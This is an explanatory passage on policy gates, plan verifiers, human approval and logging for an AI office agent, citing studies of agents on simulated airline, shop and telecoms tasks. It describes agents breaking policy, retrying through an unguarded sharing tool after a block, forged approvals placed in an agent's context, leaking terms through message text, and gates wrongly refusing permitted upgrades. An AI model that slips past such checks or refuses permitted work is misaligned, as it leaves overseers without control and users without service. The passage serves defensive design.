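A gate can enforce only what someone has turned into code. Yu and colleagues used a language model to translate the written policies of a simulated airline and shop into rules, then had software check each rule against the available tools. The software repaired or rejected 36.7% of the 79 candidate rules for the airline and 13.2% of the 53 for the shop. One of the shop's rules blocked every tool, including the ones that identify customers, until the agent had identified the customer. Other rules depended on information that the tools they applied to never receive. In a separate extraction without these checks, 8 of the airline's 14 rules and 3 of the shop's 5 could not work.

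Some faults appear only when the gate handles realistic requests. In a telecoms test, the instruction was to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment, but the model turned it into a ban on requesting payment while a bill is overdue. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying old conversations through the gate, which would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in the successful conversations. The office agent's designer can replay last month's emails in the same way before switching the gate on.

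With the corrected rules, the share of the agent's changes that violated policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline test and from 30.8% to 6.9% in the shop test. The airline agent made a third as many changes with the gate, but it didn't complete fewer tasks. All but one of the remaining violations came from gaps in the coded rules. In the shop test, 21 of the 40 violations involved two clauses for which the gate had no rule. Others occurred because the rule requiring confirmation didn't cover the tool for changing a customer's address.

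The true gaps are probably larger. The language model produced candidate rules from only 6 of the airline policy's 8 sections and 8 of the shop policy's 12. Yu and colleagues scored violations against a separate, handwritten set of rules, so a clause missing from both sets doesn't affect the reported rates. A gate that lacks a rule misses it every time, rather than sometimes as a router does, but the gate's omission is easier to find because someone can compare the code with the policy clause by clause.

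Gates can also refuse actions that the policy permits. The airline policy bans changes to basic-economy flights but allows cabin upgrades. Both use the same tool, and the coded rule blocked both. In a sample of refusals, all 15 under this rule blocked attempts to change only the cabin, and at least four of those refusals were clearly wrong.

### Checking plans and combinations of actions

A gate that checks one action at a time may block a task too late. By the time it blocks the Hartley email, the agent may already have sent Dana a message promising the draft before lunch. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by checking a plan before the agent uses any tool. A model writes the plan in a restricted programming language, and a verifier tests whether every path through the plan satisfies the coded rules. In one example, a plan to cancel a reservation omits the step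 that checks whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip. The verifier rejects the plan, and the model gets a limited number of attempts to repair it.

The agent can depart from its plan, and some plans never pass every check, so a monitor also examines each call as the agent works. When the monitor blocks a call, the agent can see from the plan which steps remain open. On 207 tasks, agents using Soteria never broke the coded rules, because the monitor blocks any call that would. No alternative exceeded 93% compliance. The more informative result is that Soteria's agents completed on average 1.7 times as many tasks as those using the best alternatives. People still had to check the rules by hand and add missing ones.

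Actions that are harmless alone can cause harm together. For example, the office agent could open the Hartley contract, copy its terms into a message and send it without an attachment. A gate that inspects only attachments would allow this. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) uses logic rules to cover such combinations, for example by blocking outside communication after the agent has read sensitive data. It also vets each tool before an agent may use it, comparing the tool's description with its behaviour in trial runs.

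The logic rules gave the right answer in all 20 test scenarios, but so did a version with handwritten scores and checks and a version that used a language model. The test therefore doesn't show that logic rules are better. Zero errors in 20 scenarios is also consistent with an error rate of up to 14%. In an office, a combination rule needs a time limit, or an agent that opens one contract in the morning may be unable to email customers for the rest of the day.

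### Asking a person

Human approval covers cases that code can't decide, such as whether an exception to the contract rule is justified. Its main limit is volume. If the rule applies 400 times a month and each approval takes two minutes, approvals take more than 13 hours a month. People who approve hundreds of routine requests are also likely to read them less carefully. The gate should therefore decide the clear cases and send only the uncertain ones to a person.

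An approver can also lack the information needed to judge a request. Santos-Grueiro points out that when a rule is missing from the agent's context, human reviewers receive decisions based on an incomplete view. An agent that never saw the contract rule might ask, "Send the draft to Dana?", and the approver would have no more reason to object than the agent did. The gate should fill in the approval screen itself, with Dana's full email address and employer, the document type and the text of the rule. For a serious rule, the approver shouldn't be the employee who made the request, since that person wants the email sent.

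Designers must also decide how much one approval covers. In Yu and colleagues' gate, it covers a single change, and the agent must ask again after a failed attempt. Without the gate, the airline agent's violation rate is 66.3%, but it would be 36.8% if one "yes" could cover a whole announced batch. For the contract rule, an approval should name one file and one recipient and expire after use. It should also reach the gate directly, since a message in the agent's context can be made to look like an approval.

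### Why a gate doesn't replace the router

A gate that stops forbidden emails can make up for the agent not seeing a rule only if code can check that rule. Soteria covers rules that software can enforce by examining tool calls, and Yu and colleagues leave out policies about what an agent may say. Many of the office agent's rules concern what it says. It must not admit liability or promise a delivery date that the factory hasn't confirmed, and it should write differently to a recently bereaved customer. A letter that breaks one of these rules can have the same tool, recipient and attachment as a letter that follows them.

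A language model could read each letter before it goes out, but it needs the applicable rules in its context, so the company still has to decide which rules to load. A model check is also slower than a coded one. In Yu and colleagues' airline test, the coded gate needed microseconds per decision, and conversations took 74% longer when a model checked each change instead.

Models can also get plain facts wrong. When Yu and colleagues used a strong model to review the verdicts of their coded checker, its verdicts differed from the checker's on 77 calls. In 30 of these, the model was factually wrong according to the records. For example, it flagged several cabin changes because the passenger might already have flown, although every flight was still in the future. A model is a reasonable check on wording, but code should handle addresses, dates and amounts.

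An agent that knows a rule can also take it into account when planning. The airline gate blocked 226 attempted changes and allowed 116. An office agent that doesn't know the contract rule will propose the email, get an error and perhaps try a sharing link next. If nobody attached the rule to the sharing tool, the second attempt will succeed.

### The office agent, configured

The company keeps one sentence in the system prompt: "Do not send contracts, including drafts, to anyone outside the company." It repeats the sentence in the description of every tool that can send or share a file. The full policy, with its definitions and exceptions, loads whenever one of those tools is available. The email tool labels each address as internal or external.

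A gate on the same tools lets a file out if the directory confirms that every recipient is an employee, or if the document register lists the file as something other than a contract. It blocks a registered contract addressed to an outsider unless the legal department has approved that file for that recipient. It holds everything else for the legal department.

Each of the other 39 safety-critical rules also has a sentence that the agent always sees, and those that code can check have a gate. The router decides which of the remaining 160 rules the agent sees, and it runs again before anything leaves the company. If the router fails or the rules don't fit, the agent can search and draft but not send, share or delete.

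When the employee asks the agent to send the Hartley draft to Dana, the agent now has the rule and a label showing that Dana is external. It will probably decline and suggest contacting the legal department. If it proposes the email anyway, the gate finds the draft in the register and blocks the email. If the attachment is an unregistered copy that someone saved to the desktop, the gate holds the email, and a lawyer sees the first page and the name of Dana's employer.

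The contract can still leak if the directory wrongly lists Dana as an employee, or if the agent pastes the terms into the body of a message. The company can reduce the first risk by checking the directory against payroll. It can reduce the second by holding outside messages for the rest of a task once the agent has opened a contract, though this makes more work for the legal department.

For each action with outside effects, the software should log:

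- the rules that applied, the rules in context, and a hash of each rule's text
- the router's input and output, including timeouts
- the proposed action, the facts the gate used, and its decision
- who approved the action, what they saw, and how long they took
- the versions of the agent's model, the router, the summarizing model and the gate's rules

The company should review the configuration when:

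- the gate blocks an action and the rule was missing from the agent's context, which reveals a fault in routing or compaction that would otherwise have gone unnoticed
- the gate blocks an action although the rule was in context
- approvers release almost everything, or decide within a few seconds
- someone adds a tool that can send information out, or changes a model, a rule or the source of the gate's facts
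- the agent enters its restricted mode more often than usual
- anyone finds a contract outside the company that the log doesn't explain
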